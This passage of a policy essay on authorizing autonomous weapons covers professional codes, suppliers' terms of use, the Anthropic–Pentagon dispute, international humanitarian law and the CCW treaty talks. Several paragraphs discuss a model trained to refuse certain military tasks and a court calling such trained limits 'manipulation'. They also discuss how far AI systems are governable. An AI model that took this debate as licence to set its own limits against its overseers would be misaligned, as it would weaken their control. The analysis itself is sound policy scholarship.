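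Human Rights Watch has argued that the stigma created by a treaty influences even states that have not joined it. This may be true of mines, since the United States did not join the treaty banning them but greatly reduced its use of them. It is less clear that a shared practice could have the same effect. People readily understand that using a banned weapon is shameful, but few would notice that an army had let a 30-minute approval run for an hour.

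Ukraine's reported ban on AI taking the final step in attacking people is a more hopeful example. Ukraine is under as much military pressure as any state, and its officials justified the rule partly as protection against friendly fire. If the rule exists and crews follow it, it has lasted because it also helps the army.

That suggests the parts of a shared practice most likely to last in a war are those that protect an army's own troops. A commander has a selfish reason to want drones that stop on time, stay inside their area and respond sensibly to a lost signal, since a stray drone may attack friendly troops. The commander has less reason to keep a 150-metre distance from civilians in enemy territory, or to send a full record to the testers within three days. Those rules protect people outside the army or serve its long-term interest, so an army is most likely to drop them when the front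 is collapsing. A military with a strong legal service and a free press at home will probably keep more of them than one without.

A shared practice could have much of its influence before a war starts. If officials buy only drones with a working timer, the drones will still have it when fighting begins, and a crew that has set it in every exercise will probably keep setting it. A desperate army could remove the timer with a software update, but it would have to do so deliberately. Adding a timer to thousands of drones during a war is much harder than keeping one that is already installed.

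Nobody has yet measured whether an agreed practice for authorization would change conduct, so the claim that it would is the weakest of the five premises. The claim is plausible for design, for training, and for limits that protect an army's own troops. It is doubtful for limits that mainly protect the other side's civilians, unless someone with power over the army insists on them.

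## Professional codes and suppliers' rules as a way to spread the practice

Engineers' associations and software companies can set rules for the people who build a brigade commander's drones, although they have no authority over the commander.

A professional code sets out what members of a profession must and must not do. A committee or a state board hears complaints and can punish members who break the rules. How much the punishment matters depends mostly on whether members need a licence to work. An American doctor who loses a state licence can't practise in that state, but a programmer expelled from a computing society can keep working as a programmer.

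| Who is bound | Licence or commission needed? | Who hears complaints | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| American doctors | Yes | State medical board | Loss of licence |
| American military lawyers | Yes | State bar and their own service | Loss of licence |
| American officers | Yes | Commanders and courts-martial | Prison and dismissal |
| Members of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | No | The association's ethics committee | Expulsion |
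| Members of IEEE, the engineers' organization | No | IEEE's ethics committee and board | Expulsion |

Few people who write weapons software need a licence. American states license engineers, but most exempt those who work for manufacturers. A national licensing exam for software engineers began in 2013, and the examiners dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it.

### What engineers have already promised

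The ACM's 2018 code requires members to avoid harm. When a system is meant to cause harm, as a weapon is, those responsible must ensure that the harm is "ethically justified" and minimize it. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they must keep reassessing it or not deploy it. A member could cite this rule against a drone that retrains itself in the field. But the code doesn't address who should approve an attack or what that person needs to know.

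IEEE members promise to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger it. It is unclear whether "the public" includes villagers in enemy territory. The duty to disclose also conflicts with secrecy. An engineer who discovers that a drone confuses tractors with tanks ought to tell someone, but could go to prison for telling a newspaper, and the code doesn't specify whom the engineer can safely tell.

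A 1999 code for software engineers, written by the ACM and IEEE's Computer Society, comes closest to a rule on approval. It lets engineers approve software only if they have "a well-founded belief that it is safe" and it has passed appropriate tests. For a weapon, "safe" can only mean safe for people who aren't the target. The rule covers the release of software but not the later decision to attack.

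IEEE went further in the 2017 draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, its guidance on autonomous systems. In a chapter on autonomous weapons, the draft noted that professional codes don't hold what engineers build to the standards they set for engineers. It asked technical organizations to promote audit trails, clearly identifiable human operators, and weapons whose behaviour those operators can predict. But the draft wasn't binding, and the 2019 edition left the chapter out. The later IEEE framework that covers nine stages of a weapon's life isn't part of the members' code either.

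Galliott and colleagues list the Pentagon's five ethical principles, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can neutralize a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are useful guidance for a designer, but they don't create a board where an outsider could complain about a particular drone.

### Officers, soldiers and their lawyers

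Soldiers have a stricter duty. Under American military law they must obey lawful orders, and they may presume an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal. Obedience is no defence if they knew the order was unlawful or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley in 1971 of murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, despite his claim that he was following orders.

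This duty fits target-by-target approval much better than advance approval. A pilot ordered to bomb a column of refugees can recognize the crime, but a soldier ordered to launch a drone over the road for six hours sees only that the commander wants to destroy tanks. If the drone hits a bus in the fifth hour, nobody had a chance to refuse that attack. The launch order may have been reckless, but a subordinate can recognize an order to murder much more easily than a reckless order, and a soldier who wrongly refuses can go to prison.

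German law gives soldiers somewhat more room to refuse orders. They may disobey an order that violates human dignity, so a German soldier might refuse to launch a weapon that chooses which people to kill. No court is known to have decided such a case, but in 2003 the German major Florian Pfaff refused to continue working on a military software project because he feared it would support the war in Iraq. A military court demoted him. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him on grounds of conscience, though its judgment did not stop the project.

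An American military lawyer must exercise "independent professional judgment" and give "candid advice", and may not knowingly assist a crime. If an officer insists on acting unlawfully, the lawyer can take the matter to a higher authority. These duties also cover advice on autonomous weapons. But a lawyer can be candid and independent without knowing how often a drone mistakes a lorry for a tank. The rules require competence in general terms and don't list the technical facts a lawyer must have before approving a target profile.

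### Doctors and executions

The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, holds that medical ethics are the same in war as in peace and that doctors must not take part in acts of hostility. A doctor who follows these rules could hardly authorize an attack. It is less clear whether a doctor may help engineers teach a drone to recognize the wounded. This help could save lives but would also improve a weapon.

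Medical bodies have gone into much more detail about executions. The American Medical Association (AMA) has opposed doctors' participation since 1980, and the World Medical Association (WMA) since 1981. The WMA's current resolution calls it unethical for doctors to participate "in any way", including by training others. The AMA lists forbidden acts, such as choosing injection sites, starting intravenous lines, prescribing the drugs and monitoring vital signs. It lets a doctor certify the death once someone else has declared it.

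Doctors have participated in executions despite the American Medical Association's (AMA) prohibition. *Physicians' Willingness to Participate in the Process of Lethal Injection for Capital Punishment* (Farber et al., 2001) reported that 41 percent of the 413 doctors who answered the survey were willing to do at least one thing the AMA forbids. Only 3 percent knew of any guidelines on the subject.

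No American medical board is known to have taken away a doctor's licence for assisting in an execution. North Carolina's board threatened discipline in 2007, but the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the board had exceeded its authority, because state law required a doctor to be present. Other states passed laws that hide participants' identities or shield them from discipline. The AMA's harshest penalty is to expel a member. Where doctors declined, prisons could often use paramedics or technicians. The US carried out more than 40 executions in 2025, the most in over a decade.

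On that record the code mostly failed to change practice, with exceptions. In February 2006 two anaesthesiologists withdrew hours before California was due to execute Michael Morales, and the state called the execution off. Their refusal mattered because a federal judge had made expert supervision a condition of using the planned drugs. California has not executed anyone since, partly because of later lawsuits and a governor's moratorium.

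The other exception comes from the armed forces. In August 2015 the American Psychological Association barred its members from taking part in national security interrogations, and by the end of that year the Pentagon had withdrawn psychologists from interrogations at Guantánamo Bay. The association had no command authority, but the Pentagon wanted licensed psychologists and did not want them to violate their profession's rules.

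### What software engineers could copy

The AMA's list of forbidden acts would be easy to copy. A version for engineers might forbid releasing a drone whose timer fails under jamming. The survey of doctors shows that a professional body also has to teach its rules, because members can't follow rules they have never heard of.

The licence and the doctor's closeness to the act are much harder to copy. A doctor at an execution knows who is about to die and what the injection will do. An engineer may write vehicle-recognition code for a camera in 2026, and a different company may put that camera into a drone in 2029. A disciplinary committee would struggle to decide whether that engineer had broken a rule on authorizing attacks.

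The two cases where the medical code worked suggest how a code could have force without a licence. The professionals' refusal carried weight because the state needed them, under a judge's order in California and under the Pentagon's own policy at Guantánamo. A defence ministry could create a similar need by requiring a qualified engineer, bound by a code, to certify that a weapon's limits work before it is fielded. An engineer's refusal to sign would then delay the weapon even if the association could only expel members. The ministry could drop the requirement if the engineers refused too often.

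### Suppliers' terms of use

Drug companies probably obstructed American executions more than doctors did. In 2011 Hospira stopped making an anaesthetic that prisons used, and Lundbeck restricted sales of a substitute. States had to look for other drugs, buy from small pharmacies or change the method, and in 2024 Alabama began using nitrogen gas. The suppliers delayed executions and made them more expensive, but didn't end them.

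Software suppliers can set similar rules in their terms of use, which bind the customer by contract. A customer who breaks the terms may lose access or face a lawsuit, but only if the supplier finds out. The supplier can also change its policy. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to work on weapons. In its current principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The reported wording discourages use in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations.

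OpenAI's ordinary terms forbid customers to use its services to develop, buy or use weapons. Its Pentagon agreement, parts of which it published in February 2026, permits all lawful purposes, but the software may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or the department's policy requires human control. That policy, Directive 3000.09, doesn't require a human to approve each target, so the restriction adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules. It still has some value because OpenAI said the contract fixes these rules as they stood at signing, so a looser directive would not loosen the contract. OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, which a drone couldn't reach if its communications were jammed.

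### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted limits on the use of Claude that went beyond existing law and policy. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

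The limit on weapons was weak in practice because it existed only in the contract. The court found that Anthropic couldn't enforce it by technical means, see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model it had delivered.

The court's order quotes both sides' documents at length. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He said the proposed limits came from what the company knew about how its models fail, and denied second-guessing how the department conducts operations. On 26 February 2026 he publicly acknowledged that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. He described the two exceptions as concerning "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making" (NDTV Profit's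 *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*).

In January, Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company three days to agree. When the deadline came, he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk.

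Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", the accusation most relevant to authorization. He later explained that at a meeting in December its leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other restriction on the decision chain. If Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, the Pentagon was right to object to it. A company executive on the telephone would know less about the situation than the commander, and would not be responsible for the attack. A fixed limit in the contract, by contrast, leaves the commander free to attack by other means.

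The Pentagon and Anthropic may have disagreed less about autonomous weapons than their language suggests. In February a Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that "operate without human involvement" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). But a commander who sends a drone out for six hours is also involved, so the Pentagon could say this and still use advance approval. Anthropic's phrase, "lethal autonomous warfare", more naturally covers the six-hour mission, but it is unclear whether it covers an attack that a supervisor can stop. A contract listing the permitted authorization regimes would have made clear whether the two sides disagreed about the weapons or only about who writes the limits.

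### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the first statute's definition of a risk, which requires an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. But she noted that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, so the ruling doesn't entitle a supplier with unwelcome terms to a contract.

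The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. The second statute covers any person who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic did this by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that its motives were irrelevant. The majority also found that the contract dispute, not the company's advocacy, had led to the ban. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith.

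The Washington ruling gives suppliers an incentive to put limits in contracts rather than in software, because the majority treated limits trained into software as manipulation. This is awkward because a trained limit works without anyone checking on the customer, whereas one that exists only in a contract is hard to enforce. A drone maker whose software refuses to attack after its timer expires might worry about facing the same argument. That worry seems smaller if the Pentagon itself ordered the timer, which is a reason to put such limits into procurement requirements.

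Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request could be found as of early December.

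Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was still a risk because its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. These restrictions are broader than the two that the California court described, and the difference remains unexplained. The same account, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

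### Whether private bodies may limit an elected government's forces

Voters can't remove a software company's chief executive or an engineering society's ethics committee, as they can a president. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier that the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its product, because commanders then can't be certain what the product will do when they need it.

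Professionals can reply that they are setting conditions on their own work. A doctor who refuses to give a lethal injection hasn't overturned the death sentence, and the state can look for someone else. Some employees of Anthropic's competitors seem to share this view. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records a brief supporting Anthropic by OpenAI and Google employees in their personal capacities, and other supporting briefs by former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

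This reply is strong when the customer knows the condition before buying and has an alternative. Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another. The reply would be much weaker if a supplier announced a new limit in the middle of an operation, or if no other product could do the job. Suppliers could meet part of Thayer's concern by stating their limits in advance and giving long notice of any change.

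The objection is in some ways stronger against professional codes than against companies. If one company refuses, the government can go to a competitor, but if every qualified engineer obeyed a code that forbade the work, no competitor could do it either. Such a code would be effective, but it would also give an unelected association something close to a veto over national defence. This risk is remote while most programmers belong to no association. It is still a reason for a code to regulate how members build such weapons and let legislatures and treaties decide whether a country may have them.

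### A specimen clause

The following clause is invented. It is written for engineers, because their current codes contain the largest gap.

> **Weapons that choose their own targets.** A member shall not design, approve or maintain software for such a weapon unless, after reasonable inquiry, the member believes that (1) the weapon cannot attack until a named person has set a target profile, an area and an expiry time; (2) the weapon stops attacking at the edge of the area or at the expiry time, and nobody can loosen any limit without a new authorization; (3) the people who authorize attacks have a written account of the known ways the weapon misidentifies targets; and (4) the weapon or its control station records who gave each authorization and when. A member who learns that a condition is not met shall tell the employer and, if the employer does not act, the authority that approved the weapon.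 The association shall not discipline a member for refusing work that breaches this clause. Following the clause does not prove that a weapon or an attack is lawful, and the clause does not endorse weapons that target people.

The clause leaves the numbers to the commander, so an engineer can comply without seeing a secret order, and a tester can check the first two conditions in a field with a jammer. A warship's crew could still use automatic missile defence by setting the authorization to expire at the end of each watch. The third condition would give authorizers the kind of warning that the Patriot crews lacked. The reporting duty specifies recipients who may lawfully see classified information, which the IEEE code doesn't do.

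A "reasonable inquiry" standard will not hold every engineer responsible for how their work is used. The engineer whose vehicle-recognition code ends up in a stranger's drone may have asked sensible questions and received honest answers that later became out of date. The association's committee couldn't examine classified software, so it would have to rely on findings by a military inspector or a court. The association can exempt members who refuse work from its own discipline, but an employer could still dismiss them unless the law or their contract prevents it.

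The ACM or IEEE could adopt the clause without any government's consent, but the heaviest penalty they could impose for breaking it would be expulsion. For the clause to have much effect, a ministry would have to require certification by engineers bound by it, or a large supplier would have to write the four conditions into its contracts. Neither is likely in Russia or China if the code comes from an American association, so drone makers there would feel little pressure to follow it.

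## What international law asks of the authorizer, and how practice could become law

The brigade commander has legal duties regardless of engineers' promises or suppliers' contracts. The main ones come from Additional Protocol I, which more than 170 states have joined. The United States and Israel have not, but they have much the same duties under customary law, which consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as legally binding.

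### The commander's duties before launch

Article 57 of the protocol applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The authorizer decides upon the attack, and the staff who prepare the target file arguably plan it. States haven't always agreed on how far down the ranks the article applies. When Switzerland joined the protocol in 1982, it accepted these duties only for officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, a condition it dropped in 2005. On an ordinary reading, a sergeant who launches a drone on his own authority is deciding upon an attack. An engineer who trained the drone two years earlier to recognize tanks probably didn't plan or decide upon one, because no particular attack was being considered then.

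Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives. Under a six-hour approval, the commander never sees the vehicle the drone will hit. A strict lawyer could conclude that nobody has verified the target and that the approval is therefore unlawful. On a more permissive reading, the commander verifies the target through the profile and the other limits, provided that anything matching them in that place is almost certainly military. State practice supports the permissive reading, since hardly any government objects to warship guns that shoot down incoming missiles without the crew examining each one. But Article 57 doesn't specify how certain the commander must be.

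The commander must also take all feasible precautions in choosing how to attack. Britain and several other states understand "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The duty therefore depends on the alternatives the commander has. In the illustrative figures for the road, the drone was far less likely to mistake a civilian vehicle for a target under the specimen order than under a six-hour approval with a loose profile. A commander who could have stopped the column under the specimen order would struggle to defend the six-hour approval. One with no scouts and a jammed link didn't have that choice, and would have to either let the column pass or judge whether the expected civilian harm was excessive.

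Article 57 also requires the aircrew to abort the depot strike if a problem "becomes apparent". No problem can become apparent if nobody is watching, but it would be odd if the duty then lapsed, because an army could escape it by not watching. Cottier (2023), in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, argues that users must be able to adjust or nullify a weapon's effects if necessary, and so must be able to foresee how it will react. Taken literally, this would rule out many ordinary missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. More plausibly, giving up the ability to cancel an attack becomes harder to justify the longer an approval lasts.

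### What a weapon review can settle

Article 36 applies much earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Human Rights Watch (2026) reminded the GGE that many states already have this legal duty, and objected to draft wording that seemed to give measures on a weapon's life cycle less weight than the text's other provisions.

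Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe three grounds for finding a weapon unlawful in itself: it is indiscriminate in the use it was designed for, it causes combatants unnecessary suffering, or it has harmful effects that nobody can control, as a virus does. They conclude that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful on any of these grounds, and they take the last to concern uncontrolled effects, not an uncontrolled weapon. That distinction works well for a drone that might hit any of twelve tanks in a desert, but less well for one searching a town, where the choice of vehicle largely determines who dies.

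In his report, by contrast, Cottier wants states to recognize that weapons which select and kill without meaningful human control can never comply with the law and are therefore already illegal. The US denies that existing law requires such control. When delegations discussed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", Australia, Germany, Britain and others supported it, while Israel, Russia and the US opposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The US said the term was new and not a requirement of IHL. Article 57 partly supports both sides, because it assigns duties to people but doesn't specify when they must look at the target.

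International law may also leave a gap when an army changes how it uses a weapon. Anderson and colleagues report that scholars widely regard reviews of new weapons as a customary duty, but don't agree that this duty covers new methods, meaning tactics and procedures. Suppose an army bought its drones for target-by-target approval and now wants to use them under advance approval. A party to Additional Protocol I must review the change whether it counts as a new weapon or a new method. The US, which isn't a party, could argue that customary law doesn't require a review because only the method has changed, although its own directive would probably require a new one.

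A review can attach conditions, for example that troops may use the drone only where civilian traffic is rare. The commander must then apply them, because even a thorough review can't establish whether the commander may attack a particular road at a particular time.

### When an advance approval goes wrong

Suppose the drone hits a village bus in the fourth hour and kills twelve people. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for deaths like these. The programmers may have warned that the machine would sometimes choose wrongly, and the more it decides for itself, the less its choices are theirs. The commander didn't choose the bus and couldn't have predicted that the machine would. Nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that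 using such weapons would be unethical.

Some governments make a legal version of this argument. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that several, including Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala, have raised concerns about an accountability gap. The organization itself sees obstacles to convicting an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine the operator can't understand, and to holding programmers and developers liable in civil courts.

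Whether the argument succeeds depends on why the drone hit the bus.

| What happened | Who might answer for it |
|---|---|
| The commander knew that refugees would use the road that afternoon and approved the attack anyway | The commander, possibly for a war crime, and the state |
| The commander relied on week-old video although a drone could have filmed the road again | The state, and the commander under military discipline |
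| A crew member disabled the timer to hit more vehicles, and the commander had ignored earlier cases | The crew member, perhaps the commander, and the state |
| The manufacturer hid tests in which the drone confused buses with tanks | The manufacturer, if a court will hear the case |
| Everyone took every feasible precaution and the software still chose the bus | Probably nobody |

The state is the easiest to hold responsible in law. It is responsible for what its armed forces do, and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes it liable to pay compensation for violations. Nobody has to prove that a particular person had a guilty mind. In 2022 the GGE agreed that this responsibility also covers violations involving autonomous weapons, as Cottier notes. The claim that nobody could be responsible is therefore wrong about states, though victims rarely collect compensation, because foreign courts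 usually can't try a state for its military operations.

Convicting the commander is harder, because war crimes generally require more than carelessness. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that a reckless attack on civilians could be enough. Judges at the International Criminal Court have interpreted its statute more strictly, as requiring intent or near-certainty about the result. A commander who knows a bus may be there and takes the risk might be guilty under the first standard but not the second. Relying on the week-old video would probably not lead to a conviction under either, but many armies can punish such negligence as a failure of duty.

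Command responsibility doesn't fill this gap, because it applies only when a human subordinate breaks the law. Under Article 86, superiors can be responsible if they had information from which they should have concluded that a subordinate was about to commit a breach, and they didn't take feasible steps to prevent it. The doctrine covers the crew member who disabled the timer but not the drone, so a court would have to judge the commander's own decision to launch.

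A lawsuit against the manufacturer may also fail. In the US, a 1988 Supreme Court decision generally protects military suppliers that followed reasonably precise, government-approved specifications and warned the government of dangers they knew about. A manufacturer that hid its test results would lose this protection, but victims abroad would still face other obstacles.

The last row of the table best supports Sparrow's argument. But the law has never made someone criminally responsible for every civilian death. In October 2015, an American gunship with a full human crew attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Military investigators found violations of the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody, because it concluded that none of them had meant to hit a hospital.

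The responsibility gap in criminal punishment is therefore real and older than autonomous weapons, but advance approval could widen it. At Kunduz, investigators could question the crew about what they saw and why they fired. They would have fewer human decisions to examine if a drone had operated alone for four hours. As Amoroso and Tamburrini warned, the commander can also claim that the battlefield had changed. A written duty to check the road again, limit the approval and keep a record would make that defence harder, because investigators could compare the commander's conduct with a more specific standard than "feasible".

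### What the experts agreed in September

The GGE's text doesn't create such a duty, but it comes closer than earlier consensus documents. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the UN documents, summarizes the elements. States should operate these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, and responsibility for using them cannot pass to a machine. States should suitably limit an operation's scale, target types, duration and area, and make it possible, where feasible, to stop or neutralize the weapon. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias.

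This covers several lines of the specimen order for the column. A commander could follow every element and still approve an attack for six hours, since "suitable" limits have no numbers and the ability to stop is required only where feasible. But setting no time limit at all would be hard to reconcile with the text. According to the same report, the text doesn't treat a weapon as autonomous when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target and the timing, so it doesn't cover target-by-target approval.

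Human Rights Watch welcomed the text's affirmation of human judgment and control, but criticized what Russia, the US and other states took out. Besides predictability and the related requirements, those states removed references to design, development and ethical considerations, and they narrowed the scope from international law generally to IHL.

Deleting the language on design matters because a commander can use a timer only if engineers installed one. Narrowing the scope to IHL matters outside battle because the text then gives a police chief no guidance on approving an autonomous weapon. But existing duties still apply, whether or not the text mentions them.

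### A mandate without the word "negotiate"

States had to decide in November what to do with these elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol within a year. The US proposed a non-binding document on a five-year schedule. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a timetable between the two (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

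| | What states would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peruvian chair | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia blocked the conference agenda on the first day, and states never adopted one. The most detailed published account of the closed-door bargaining is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), which appeared in a newsletter that openly favours a treaty. According to Løvold, a majority supported the chair's plan early in the week but kept weakening it to win over Russia and the US. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the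 morning on Saturday, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by half past three.

The adopted mandate requires the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" but didn't name them. The GGE must also recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol. It will meet in March and in August and September 2027, and deliver its report in 2028.

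This still goes further than the previous mandate, which called only for elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument remains possible (A News). But any state can block that recommendation, and the two states that most clearly opposed a binding instrument this year will take part.

### What 163 votes mean

Three weeks before the conference, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, for a resolution calling on the CCW's members to move to negotiations. Russia, the US, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained.

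The vote shows broad support, but for something weaker than campaigners sometimes suggest. The passage Løvold quotes calls for negotiations on "an instrument", without specifying that it must be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, counted 76 states that wanted to start negotiating on the basis of the GGE's elements, 70 of them members of the CCW. That is far fewer than the 130 that favour a binding instrument in general. These 76 had endorsed drafts from before the last round of deletions.

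Some of the support comes from states with modern armed forces. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a UN working paper on behalf of 44 states that were ready to negotiate. Seventeen of those states, including France and Germany, belong to NATO. The sponsors of the resolutions have mostly been smaller military powers. Twenty-one states submitted the previous year's draft, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and none of them has nuclear weapons.

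General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states. They can be evidence that states already accept a rule as law, but a call to negotiate a rule suggests that many states think the rule doesn't exist yet.

### Whether existing law is enough

Supporters of a treaty want a minimum that every army must meet. Article 57 makes nearly everything depend on what is feasible, and the army that made the mistake usually judges what was feasible. A treaty could prohibit some approvals, so that a commander couldn't defend an attack just by citing the pressures of the moment. Ministries would also have to ensure that the weapons they buy have the necessary limits built in, which a duty that applies only at the time of attack can't achieve.

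Opponents reply that the law already applies to every weapon. The United States made this point in a submission to the UN that also described its Political Declaration on military AI, a list of ten voluntary measures. In its November paper, as 日本時事新聞 reports, the US argued that states can revise a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had demonstrated a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. Breaking Defense (2023) described an American fear that a treaty would restrict useful technology for the countries that obey it and do nothing about faulty algorithms elsewhere.

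Anderson and colleagues illustrate the argument about civilians with Libya in 2011, where NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow, and could not stay overhead long enough, to hit moving vehicles in towns full of civilians. A faster system leaves less time for civilians to arrive between identification and attack. This is a good argument for letting a drone finish an attack on a vehicle that a pilot has just marked, but a weaker one for advance approval, because the machine may strike within seconds of identifying a target while the human's information is hours old.

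The phrase "a minimum everyone must meet" is also too strong, because a protocol binds only the states that join it. The ban on blinding lasers, a frequent model for a treaty on autonomous weapons, had 111 parties in May 2026. Japan's government argued in 2024 that rules would be effective only if the countries with advanced technology took part. If Russia and the US stayed out, a treaty might bind Austria's brigade commanders without changing anything for those in Ukraine.

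Still, the American argument depends on general duties giving reasonably consistent results, and there is little evidence that they do. States can't agree whether those duties require human judgment and control. Guidance would help if it answered the questions on which commanders now differ, but the GGE's consensus text shows how easily such answers get left out. The better case for a treaty is that it could settle a few of these questions, such as whether an approval must expire, for the states that join.

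### Manuals, and a document on private soldiers

The simplest way for practice to become law starts with one government writing it into its own military manual, without negotiations in Geneva. In 1863 President Lincoln issued a code for the Union army, which the law professor Francis Lieber had drafted. Other armies copied it, and it influenced the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, which bound many states. The Pentagon's current Law of War Manual already has a passage on autonomous weapons that treats distinction and proportionality as duties of people, not of machines. A ministry could add to its own manual a rule that every advance approval must have an expiry time, but the next minister could remove the rule and other armies could ignore it.

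Expert manuals cover several countries at once. They require respected specialists who know military practice, and states willing to use the manuals. The San Remo Manual of 1994 restated the law of war at sea after six years of work by lawyers and naval officers acting in a personal capacity. It was never binding, but navies put much of it into their own manuals. It drew on naval officers' long experience and met an obvious need, since the main treaties dated from 1907.

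The Tallinn Manual on cyber operations has a more mixed record. Experts invited by a NATO-linked centre in Estonia wrote it, and the first edition appeared in 2013. Government lawyers consult it often, but states have rejected some of its positions. Britain, for instance, said in 2018 that it didn't accept a separate rule against violating another state's sovereignty in cyberspace. A manual on authorizing autonomous attacks would probably resemble Tallinn more than San Remo, because states have little settled, public practice for experts to restate.

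The Montreux Document of 2008 is the closest model for a best practice. Switzerland and the ICRC developed it with governments after private military companies killed civilians in Iraq. One part restates existing legal duties, and the other lists 73 good practices for hiring and supervising the companies. The document isn't binding. Seventeen states, including the US and China, endorsed it at first, and about 60 support it now.

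A similar document could restate Articles 36 and 57 and then list practices such as an expiry time and a named authorizer. States could endorse the list without admitting that the law requires those practices. Montreux also led to a code for the companies themselves in 2010 and an association to monitor it, and some governments have made membership a condition of contracts. But states can decline to endorse such a document. Russia never endorsed Montreux, and the Wagner Group went on to fight in Ukraine, Syria and Africa with little regard for it.

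### How a habit becomes custom

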